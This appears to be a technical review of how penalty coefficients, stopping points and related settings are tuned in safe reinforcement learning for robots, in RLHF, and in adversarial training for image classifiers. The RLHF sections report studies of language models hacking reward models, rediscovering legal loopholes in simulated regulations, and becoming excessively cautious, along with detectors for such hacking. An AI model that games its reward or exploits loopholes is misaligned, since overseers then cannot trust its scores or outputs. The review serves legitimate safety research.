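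Def-MARL, a method for robot teams by Zhang, So and colleagues, sets a ceiling z on the task's own cost (such as the distance left to the goal) and trains policies for many values of z. At run time, each robot picks the lowest ceiling that it predicts it can meet safely. Because the method subtracts z instead of multiplying the constraint by a growing number, a large z doesn't make training steps larger.

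Def-MARL has settings of its own, but safety declined gradually when the researchers changed them. One is a margin that allows for errors in predicting danger. On one task, lowering it from 0.5 to 0 reduced the share of robots that stayed safe from 100% to 93.4%. Another is the highest value of z used in training:

| Highest z, relative to the usual value | Robots that stayed safe | Task cost (lower is better) |
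|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93.8% | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 0.155 |
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.162 |
| 1.5 | 99.0% | 0.165 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 0.228 |

If a developer requires 98% of robots to stay safe, every tested penalty of at least half the usual value meets this requirement. The usual value varies by task, however. For the two tasks with jointed robots, the researchers set it by training without the constraint, recording the highest task cost and doubling it. This procedure is easier to repeat than trial and error, but it still has to be carried out for each new task.

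The evidence for a third approach is more mixed. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Their controller sets a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit, so the cost doesn't have to meet the limit at once. It also estimates how much of the change in cost comes from influences other than the multiplier, and compensates for them. The algorithm calculates one of its gains from the observed costs, so the developer doesn't have to choose it.

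Two gains and the speed of tightening still have to be chosen. The researchers describe the method as robust to these choices, and most of the values they tested beat the older updates, but some did not. The following results show the share of training episodes that broke the limit in CarPush, where a simulated car pushes a box, for two underlying learning algorithms.

| Multiplier update | PPO | TRPO |
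|---|---|---|
| ADRC, gain 1 | 86% | 36% |
| ADRC, gain 0.1 | 16% | 33% |
| ADRC, gain 0.01 | 43% | 20% |
| PID | 67% | 38% |
| Standard | 46% | 40% |

With PPO, the highest gain did worse than either older method, and raising or lowering the gain tenfold from 0.1 more than doubled the violations. With TRPO, all three gains did better than the older methods. A developer who tuned the gain with one algorithm could not safely assume it would work with the other.

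Chance may explain part of this pattern. When the researchers varied the speed of tightening on the same task with PPO, the violation rate was 45%, 16%, 57%, 12% and 34% at five evenly spaced values. A real effect of the setting would probably be smoother. The standard update's violation rate was 46% in these sweeps but averaged 68% over five seeds in the main comparison, with a spread of 19 points. The sweep tables don't report variation between seeds, so they can't establish where the safe range ends.

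"First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space" (2020) reported that the performance of its method, FOCOPS, was not very sensitive to its settings. When Belouadah and colleagues ran FOCOPS as a baseline six years later, its average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on several tasks, including 30.8 on PointGoal and 31.0 on a similar task with a car. They may not have tuned it as carefully as its developers did. But if FOCOPS needed retuning for these tasks, the insensitivity reported in 2020 did not extend to them.

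### What a safe average cost establishes

When a developer reports that a tuned system met its constraint, this usually means only that the average cost was under the limit in the training environment at the end of training.

A policy can keep its average cost within the limit and still exceed the limit in many episodes. In the three-policy example, a robot that was reckless in 5 out of 12 episodes (42%), with a cost of 60 each time, and idle in the other 7 would have an average cost of exactly 25 and satisfy the constraint. In the ADRC study, Zhang and colleagues tested four trained policies for a simulated swimming robot. All had average costs between 16.8 and 22.4, but between 12% and 38% of their episodes exceeded the limit.

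If each episode has to be safe, the developer needs to measure the share of episodes that exceed the limit and use it to choose settings. Training with a stricter limit may help, as Spoor and colleagues suggest, but the developer then also has to tune how much stricter to make it.

Averages over training runs hide failures in the same way. On one running task with a cost limit of 400, the best fixed multiplier in Spoor and colleagues' study gave an average cost of 284 across ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 428, so at least one run must have been far over the limit. A developer who deploys a single trained policy needs to test that policy, whatever the method's average cost.

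Results from the end of training are also a poor guide to safety during training. On CarPush with PPO, 68% of training episodes broke the limit under the standard update, 62% under PID and 42% under ADRC, averaged over five seeds. CSPO finished one car-driving task with an average cost of 24.0, just within its limit, after an average of 117 violations per run. These violations may not matter if all the training takes place in simulation, but they matter a great deal if a physical robot is learning among people, because the multiplier's starting value and learning rate then help determine how many accidents happen before the policy becomes safe.

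The multiplier usually has no role after training. The robot uses only the finished policy, so the penalty can't rise if conditions change and costs increase. When Zhang and colleagues added moderate noise to the swimming task, the average cost under one ADRC method stayed at about 18, but the share of test episodes over the limit rose from 12% to 28%. A developer who monitored only the average cost would have missed this increase. With more noise, the share fell to 5% and then rose to 29%.

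Tests outside the training environment are rarer. Zhang, So and colleagues ran Def-MARL on small physical drones, with 16 different starting positions in each of two tasks, and recorded no safety violations. This is better evidence about real use than a simulated average, but 16 runs of a task without a violation are still consistent with a true failure rate as high as 17%.

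## Choosing the KL penalty and stopping point in RLHF

RLHF has no exact measure of a good answer, unlike the robot experiments, where the simulator counted collisions exactly. A reward model scores the answers, but it has learned from a limited number of human comparisons and gives some bad answers high scores. A language model trained to raise those scores usually improves at first, then produces more and more answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. This is called reward hacking, and training past the point where true quality peaks is called overoptimisation. An overoptimised model can be less safe, less useful or both, depending on which errors it exploits.

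Developers limit the problem with two settings. The KL penalty lowers the model's reward as it diverges from a reference model, usually the model before RLHF. The stopping point is set to end training before the errors outweigh the gains from further training.

### The objective and its solution

RLHF with a KL penalty tries to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically. If every answer the trained model gives is ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of divergence.

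The objective has a known exact solution, which Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use as the baseline for their experiments:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts with its probability under the reference model, and training multiplies that by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. When β is large, the factors are all close to 1 and the model hardly changes, but as β shrinks, the highest-scoring answers come to dominate, even if they were rare under the reference model.

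Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives a poor answer 60% of the time, a good one 39.9% of the time, and a bad one that the reward model mistakenly overrates the remaining 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 3, respectively.

| β | Poor answer | Good answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.6% | 42.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 35.2% | 63.6% | 1.2% |
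| 0.5 | 15.2% | 74.6% | 10.2% |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 33.1% | 65.1% |

If the policy must produce the exploit at most 5% of the time and the good answer at least 60% of the time, β must lie between about 0.61 and 1.2. The solution depends only on the ratio r/β, so a new reward model whose scores are twice as spread out would shift this range to about 1.2 to 2.4. A policy trained with that reward model at β = 1 would produce the exploit 10% of the time.

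Real training often stops before it reaches this solution, which is why the stopping point matters as well as β.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true quality rises and falls during training. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the score from the large one, which they treated as the true reward.

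With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward in reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient b controls how quickly overoptimisation erodes the gain. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold at the very start of training. Its slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

The gain has vanished by the time log d reaches a/b. The following values are constructed, with a = 1 for both reward models.

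| | b = 0.4 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 20 | 7.4 |
| Gain at the peak | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| KL at which the gain vanishes | 148 | 55 |

A developer who reused the first reward model's best stopping point for the second would get 82% of the available gain. With a third reward model at b = 0.7, stopping at the same KL would leave the language model worse than before RLHF.

The formula also gives the width of the usable range. If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the gain as a share of the peak gain is x(1 − log x) for any a and b. The gain stays above 90% of its peak for x between about 0.59 and 1.48, which is roughly a sixfold range of KL. This range is 7 to 44 for the first reward model and 2.6 to 16 for the second, so stopping at a KL of 10 would work well for both. The range isn't especially narrow, but it shifts between reward models, and measuring only one curve doesn't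 show how far it will shift for the next.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a could stay the same for every reward model size while b changed smoothly with size, much as in the example. Language model size mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

Direct alignment algorithms, which train on human comparisons without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, when GPT-4's preferences stand in for the true reward, the same formula fits these algorithms with half the error of a quadratic curve.

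### How preference data moves the stopping point

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data led to higher true reward and less overoptimisation, but they could not describe the relationship as cleanly as they could for model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for it. They assume that the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL budget and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

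σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

While the KL budget K is smaller than the data term, raising it can allow a larger gain. Once K exceeds the data term, extra KL can't raise the ceiling on the gain and gives the model more room to exploit errors. The data term grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They mainly used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, rather than reinforcement learning. For the smallest reward model, the best true reward grew in proportion to √log M, with an R² of 0.992. But log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so for that model the evidence supports slow growth more strongly than the exact formula.

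A developer can use the rule to adjust an existing KL budget when the amount of data changes, but not to set the first budget, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. A budget measured with best-of-n also doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more KL for the same improvement.

### Penalty or early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained most of their models without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the true reward still depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the model settle closer to that point, which had the same effect on true reward as stopping sooner. The penalty did raise the reward model's score at a given KL, which widened the gap between that score and the true reward.

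If this held generally, developers could leave β at zero and tune only the stopping point. But the researchers warned that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they had mostly used default values for the other settings.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared two values of the KL coefficient β while training a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but increased how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. This fits Gao and colleagues' account, since a higher coefficient and an earlier stop would both have kept the model closer to its starting point. Comparing only two values doesn't show where the usable range begins or ends.

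After one pass through the data with the unmodified reward, the model won only 0.1% of comparisons with its starting version, adjusted for answer length. A 50% win rate would have meant no change. Fu and colleagues' method, PAR, replaces the score r with sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference answer. This keeps the reward from exceeding 1, so raising an already high score adds little reward. With PAR, the trained model won 70.8% of comparisons.

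The comparison used each method's model after one full pass, so it shows the effect of training too long with the raw reward. An earlier raw-reward checkpoint would have done better. PAR also has a practical advantage because its performance stayed high for longer, which made the exact stopping point less important. How the reward is bounded still matters. Clipping the score to within one standard deviation of its running average gave a win rate of 0.0%, perhaps because the limits rose along with the scores.

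### When one coefficient is right for safety and wrong for usefulness

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested a KL penalty on helpful and harmless prompts separately. It also introduced InfoRM, a reward model designed to discard features of an answer that are irrelevant to human preferences. GPT-4 compared answers from models trained with InfoRM to those from models trained with a standard reward model, with and without the penalty. The table shows how often InfoRM won, so a lower number is better for the standard reward model.

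| Language model | Helpful, no penalty | Helpful, penalty | Harmless, no penalty | Harmless, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5% | 64.4% | 63.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5% | 63.1% | 69.2% | 25.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1% | 62.1% | 69.7% | 29.7% |

On the harmless prompts, the KL penalty greatly helped the standard reward model with all four language models. On the helpful prompts, it helped modestly with two and hurt with the two Llama models, especially Llama3. A developer who tuned β on harmless prompts alone could easily choose a value that needlessly reduces the model's helpfulness.

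A safety score can also hide reward hacking. Miao and colleagues count excessive caution as a form of it, alongside repetitive and off-topic answers. A model that refuses almost everything would have a very low attack success rate, so a developer who tuned β by that rate alone would not notice the problem.

### Changing the reference model or the shape of the penalty

Gao and colleagues' result suggests that tuning β only moves a model along one curve. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) reached a better curve by using reference resets. This method, taken from earlier work, periodically replaces the reference model with the current model, so the penalty restarts from zero.

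According to the exact solution, resets should have the same effect as lowering β. Each completed round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so i rounds should produce the same model as a single run with coefficient β/i. The researchers tested this by comparing resets at β = 0.3 with ordinary training at β = 0.06. After the equivalent of five rounds, the reward model's scores were similar, but resets produced a much higher true reward.

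In the main comparison, the researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they tried six values of β between 0.03 and 0.08 for ordinary training.

| Language model | Best ordinary training | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
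| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The numbers are win rates against reference summaries. For three of the four models, resets beat every fixed coefficient the researchers tried. The best result from a sweep over β can therefore fall well short of what is possible with the same reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues think that reward hacking often involves sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the model would lose most of the gain. They also think that long training between resets moves the model to flatter regions. They tried to favour flatter regions directly by replacing the KL penalty with γ times the squared size of the reward's gradient. On a set of general instructions, this gradient regularisation raised a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 26.3% before RLHF to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for a tuned KL penalty.

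This replaces β with another setting that needs tuning. On the summarisation task, Pythia 1B had the following win rates with one seed per value:

| γ | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 48.7% |
| 0.001 | 58.4% |
| 0.003 | 55.5% |
| 0.01 | 47.6% |

On the instruction task, the researchers used γ = 0.03 as the best value for a Qwen model, 30 times the best value here. They describe the method's response to γ as predictable, and in their mathematics experiments a value of 0.001 worked without further tuning. For RLHF, though, they had to tune γ as well as β.

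In the same study, the stopping point varied widely between runs. The researchers ran the whole process three times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including training the reward model and choosing the settings. The stopping rule ended training after 30, 41 and 20 minutes with a KL penalty, and after 22, 8.5 and 17 minutes with gradient regularisation. A fixed training time copied from one run would have been far too long or too short for another.

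### Errors that no coefficient removes

A KL penalty discourages behaviour that was rare in the reference model, but it does much less to reduce bad behaviour that the reference model already shows.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained language models in simulations of tax rules, airline pricing and other regulated activities. The models earned reward for good outcomes under the rules, and the researchers counted how many historically documented loopholes they rediscovered. In three of these simulations, they varied the KL coefficient:

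| β | Share of known loopholes found |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 0.001 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 73% |

Increasing the KL coefficient 500-fold had no visible effect. Results within a single simulation varied widely between neighbouring values, so the sweep could have missed a small benefit, but it would have shown a large one. One likely reason is that the model was already good at finding loopholes before reinforcement learning, so keeping it close to that starting point offers little protection. Across all 32 simulations based on real regulations, picking the untrained model's highest-scoring plans uncovered 54% of the known loopholes, compared with 61% after reinforcement learning.

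The exact solution has the same limit. If a correct answer and a wrong one receive equal scores, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference model for any value of β.

Li, Pandey and Chen tested how real training departs from this, using a tiny language model that learned single-digit multiplication. An automatic checker rewarded the correct answer to each of 64 problems, but also one wrong answer per problem. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, ordinary training made the model less likely to give it on that problem. The other 63 problems penalised that answer, and the effect carried over because all the problems shared the same weights.

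Here a KL penalty of β = 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. It held the model to the reference model's mixture of right and wrong answers, which removed the benefit completely. The setting is far simpler than RLHF on a real language model, and the checker was a fixed rule not based on human preferences, but the result disproves the assumption that a larger β is always the cautious choice.

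Kwa and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically that the KL penalty can fail when the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. The penalised objective has a maximum of β log E[exp(r/β)], where the average is over the reference model's answers. If the probability of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential as the score increases, this average is infinite for every β, and the penalty no longer limits the score.

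For example, suppose the chance that an answer from the reference model scores above R is 1/R². One answer in a trillion then scores above a million, and those answers average two million. A model that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 2,000, at a KL of only about 0.02. If those scores are errors, its answers are no better than before. The argument requires unbounded scores, so it doesn't apply to a bounded reward such as PAR's. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with lighter-tailed errors, so this may not be how the penalty usually fails in practice.

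### Separate models for reward and harm

A single reward model combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, so someone has to decide how much each should count. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) scores them separately. Human judges compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, which predicts how harmful an answer is. Training then uses the Lagrangian method used for the robots, with a limit on the average predicted cost and an automatically adjusted multiplier λ.

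The developer must still choose the cost limit, the multiplier's settings and, if training includes a KL penalty, β. Good values will probably differ between tasks, as they did for the robots.

Unlike with the robots, the cost here is also a prediction. With both a multiplier λ and a KL penalty β, the exact solution weights each answer by exp((r − λc)/β), where r is its predicted reward and c its predicted cost. If the cost model wrongly gives a harmful answer a cost of zero, raising λ leaves that answer's weight unchanged and increases its share of the model's output, because the weights of answers with positive costs shrink. The average predicted cost can then meet the limit while the true harm exceeds it.

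Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they multiplied the penalties in their simulated regulations by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole but largely didn't change the share of loopholes that the models eventually found. A loophole is by definition a plan that the rules fail to penalise, so heavier penalties could do little to discourage it. This is indirect evidence about Safe RLHF, which uses an adaptive multiplier on a learned cost model rather than fixed multipliers on written rules.

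Fu and colleagues tested one component of Dai and colleagues' method, a regularisation term in reward model training. The term did not prevent reward hacking in their setup, where the win rate fell to 0.0%. They did not test the full method, so this result is only weak evidence about it.

### Finding a signal to tune by

The most convenient way to choose β, training with several values and keeping the model with the highest score, selects for reward hacking because the score continues to rise after true quality has started to fall. In Fu and colleagues' runs with the raw reward, a developer watching only the score would have seen steady progress.

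Training runs can differ greatly even when their rewards have levelled off near the same value. In one version of Li, Pandey and Chen's experiment, the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem. Learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 both brought the checker's reward to within 0.001 of its maximum. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong hardly changed on average at the lower rate, but rose by 60 percentage points at the higher one. The reward gave no basis for preferring the lower rate, which the researchers' tie-breaking rule happened to choose.

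The developer therefore needs a second source of information. Human judgements of the trained model's own answers are the most direct, but they are expensive. Comparing five values of β at ten stopping points each would involve 50 candidates. Each candidate would need about 800 judgements, or 40,000 in total, for a difference of five percentage points between two win rates near 50% to be twice its standard error.

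Most of the studies above used another model as the judge. Ackermann and colleagues chose the stopping point on the instruction task by win rate according to GPT-4.1 Nano, the same model that supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the final results. Their comparison is fair to each method because the same model judged them all, but it can't reveal GPT-4.1 Nano's own errors.

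Miao and colleagues propose a way to detect reward hacking with their reward model, InfoRM. The detector measures the share of the trained model's answers whose internal representations in InfoRM fall far outside the pattern of the starting model's answers. In their experiments, this share stayed low early in training and rose sharply when reward hacking began, so they propose using it to choose settings and decide when to stop. The detector needs no new human labels, but it can flag answers that are unusual without being bad. It also depends on InfoRM, since outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably indicate hacking.

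The detector is much less useful as an independent check if the developer also trains against it. Miao and colleagues did this in one version of their method, which penalises answers for their distance from the starting model's pattern. The share of outliers stayed low, but this would happen whether the penalty prevented reward hacking or only changed it into forms that the detector misses. Their separate GPT-4 comparisons suggest that the answers did improve.

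## Choosing step size, weight decay and stopping time in adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to withstand them. The training attack is a proxy, like the reward model in RLHF, because the finished model will also face other attacks. The model can learn to withstand only the attack used in training, and it can lose the robustness it gained if training runs too long. Both failures depend on the hyperparameters, and accuracy on unattacked inputs often rises while they happen.

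Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. An attacker can change the pixels in a picture of a stop sign so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, but the classifier may mistake the sign for a different one.

### The min-max objective

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f_θ a classifier with weights θ. The loss ℓ is larger the more wrong the classifier is. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

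min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε

The inner maximisation finds the most damaging small change δ to each image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the classifier labels the changed image correctly. Many studies use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, which means the attack can change each colour value by at most 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

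Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximate attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size α, moving every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and clips the total change back to the allowed range after each step. Training with N-step PGD takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training.

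| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Perturbation size ε | The largest change the attack may make |
| Attack step size α | How far each step moves the pixels |
| Number of attack steps | How thoroughly the attack searches |
| Weight decay | How strongly training shrinks the weights |
| Learning-rate schedule | How the size of weight updates changes over time |
| Stopping time | Which version of the model the developer keeps |

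The perturbation size is also part of the safety claim, since a model that is robust at 8/255 may fail at 12/255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A stronger attack might find more errors, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Many studies measure it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

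### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, showed that fast single-step adversarial training can work if the attack starts from a randomly perturbed image instead of the original. Their best version took 12 minutes and reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while seven-step PGD took 69 minutes and reached 51%. They tested the models using a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts and averaged the results over three seeds.

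| Start of the training attack | Step size | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random change | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random change | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random change | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In a sweep of step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy rose until the step size reached 10/255, but it was 0% above 11/255. A developer who tuned for the highest robust accuracy would therefore have chosen a step size just below the ones that failed. Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since it was highest at a step size where robust accuracy was 0%.

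Wong and colleagues used the term catastrophic overfitting for a failure in which a reasonably robust model loses all its robustness within a couple of epochs, yet still resists the one-step attack used in training.

Their explanation is that the training attack becomes too uniform. If every attack starts from the original image and takes a full step, each pixel changes by exactly ε, up or down, or not at all. The model can learn to handle those values without becoming robust to the ones in between. A random start adds variety, but a step of 16/255 removes it, because from any starting point within ±8/255 the step reaches or overshoots the edge of the allowed range, and clipping puts the pixel exactly on the edge. With step size α, the share of pixels that end on the edge is α/(2ε), which is 62.5% at 10/255 and 100% at 16/255. This doesn't explain why training collapsed just above 11/255,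 where the share is about 69%.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured how accuracy changed with distance along the FGSM direction, before and after the collapse. Before it, accuracy fell as the image moved further, so the full step was the most harmful. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step and rose again beyond that, so the one-step attack jumped over the vulnerable region and landed where the model was correct. PGD, with its smaller steps, could still find the errors. Because the training attack no longer produced mistakes, it provided little signal for repairing the model.

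In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the model's weights every 100 batches to examine a collapse more closely. Between two consecutive saves, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while ordinary accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from a robust version of the model to a collapsed one. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the model lost 69–77% of its robustness. A developer who watches only the training loss would miss the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular trigger sets off.

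The largest safe step size depends on other settings. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs, compared with Wong and colleagues' 30, and used a different learning-rate schedule. Their training collapsed at any step size above 8/255, both at ε = 8/255 and at ε = 16/255. The step size Wong and colleagues recommended, α = 1.25ε (10/255 at ε = 8/255), would have failed in both cases.

Smaller steps avoid the collapse but train the model against weaker attacks than it will face. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that it works better to stop clipping the perturbation after the step. This raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.6% to 47.6% and increased the largest perturbation size without a collapse from 8/255 to 11/255.

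Developers can also stop training when they detect the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images after each epoch and ended training when robust accuracy suddenly dropped. At a step size of 16/255, this check raised the final robust accuracy from 0% to 40.38%, but ordinary accuracy was only 70.93% because training had ended early.

### Robust overfitting

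Multi-step training has a slower failure mode. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on new images peaks partway through training and then declines, even as the model keeps improving on attacked versions of its training images. They called this robust overfitting.

| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
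|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and lasted only briefly. Changing the learning rate more smoothly lowered the peak and made the decline smoother, but didn't prevent it.

The choice of stopping time distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES, a training method that balances ordinary and robust accuracy, reached a reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which researchers considered a substantial improvement on plain PGD training. With the same network and test attack, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain PGD training by stopping early. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could match almost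 all the recent gains from newer algorithms.

They picked these best versions using test images, which can inflate the result. But when they chose the stopping point using 1,000 held-out training images instead, the result was almost as good (53.1% compared with 53.3% on a smaller network). They also tuned several other remedies, including stronger weight decay and two ways of altering the training images, but none beat early stopping on its own. Only adding 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, clearly improved on it, and that still required stopping at the right time.

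### Weight decay and unfair comparisons

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the training settings of 21 published methods. Four used a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴, nine used 2 × 10⁻⁴ and eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴. To test whether the difference mattered, they trained the same network with plain PGD training at all three values.

| Weight decay | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
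|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 52.19% |

Ordinary accuracy varied by less than 0.3 percentage points, while robust accuracy varied by almost 6. A developer who tuned weight decay for ordinary accuracy would have picked the middle value and lost 3.5 points of robust accuracy.

Differences this large can reverse the ranking of two methods. Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES, whose original software used 2 × 10⁻⁴.

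| Method | Weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

TRADES is better at either weight decay value. But if one team runs TRADES with its original weight decay and another runs plain training with the higher value, plain training appears better by more than a point. A fair comparison has to give both methods the same settings or tune each equally hard. Identical settings are easier to check, but they can suit one method better than the other.

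More weight decay isn't always better. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, found that low values led to robust overfitting, while high values kept the network from learning the training data. Some overfitting remained even at the best fixed value. Their alternative recalculates the weight decay at every step:

λ_t = c × (size of the loss gradient) / (size of the weights)

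This keeps the pull towards smaller weights proportional to the pull from the loss. The developer chooses c instead of λ. Across six datasets, the best fixed λ ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻³, a factor of 10,000, while the best c varied by a factor of only about 5. A value of c from one dataset is therefore a much better starting point for the next.

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive rule raised robust accuracy from 45.19% to 50.03%, but Pang and colleagues had reached 52.19% with a fixed weight decay, a somewhat larger network and a different schedule. Some of the gain may therefore come from compensating for other suboptimal settings.

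### Whether newer methods have removed the failures

Some recent methods avoid catastrophic overfitting in most runs but can fail when the seed or dataset changes. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods, most of them fast, using the same networks and training schedule, no extra data, and three seeds per method. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation between seeds.

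| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 26.64% ± 0.13 |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 14.41% ± 3.29 |
| ELLE | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 21.21% ± 2.37 |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 21.44% ± 0.23 |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 26.90% ± 0.17 |

ELLE's average on CIFAR-10 doesn't reflect a typical run. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce the same figures. NuAT was among the best methods on CIFAR-10 and the worst of the five on CIFAR-100, so good results with several seeds on one dataset don't show that a method's settings will work on another. Averaging the weights during training added about six points to multi-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues also used weight averaging, to preserve a language model's refusals.

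Pan's 2026 method uses this running average of the weights to recover from a collapse. It checks robust accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and resets the weights to the average if accuracy falls more than 8 points below its previous best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard, while none collapsed with it and robust accuracy averaged 50.45%.

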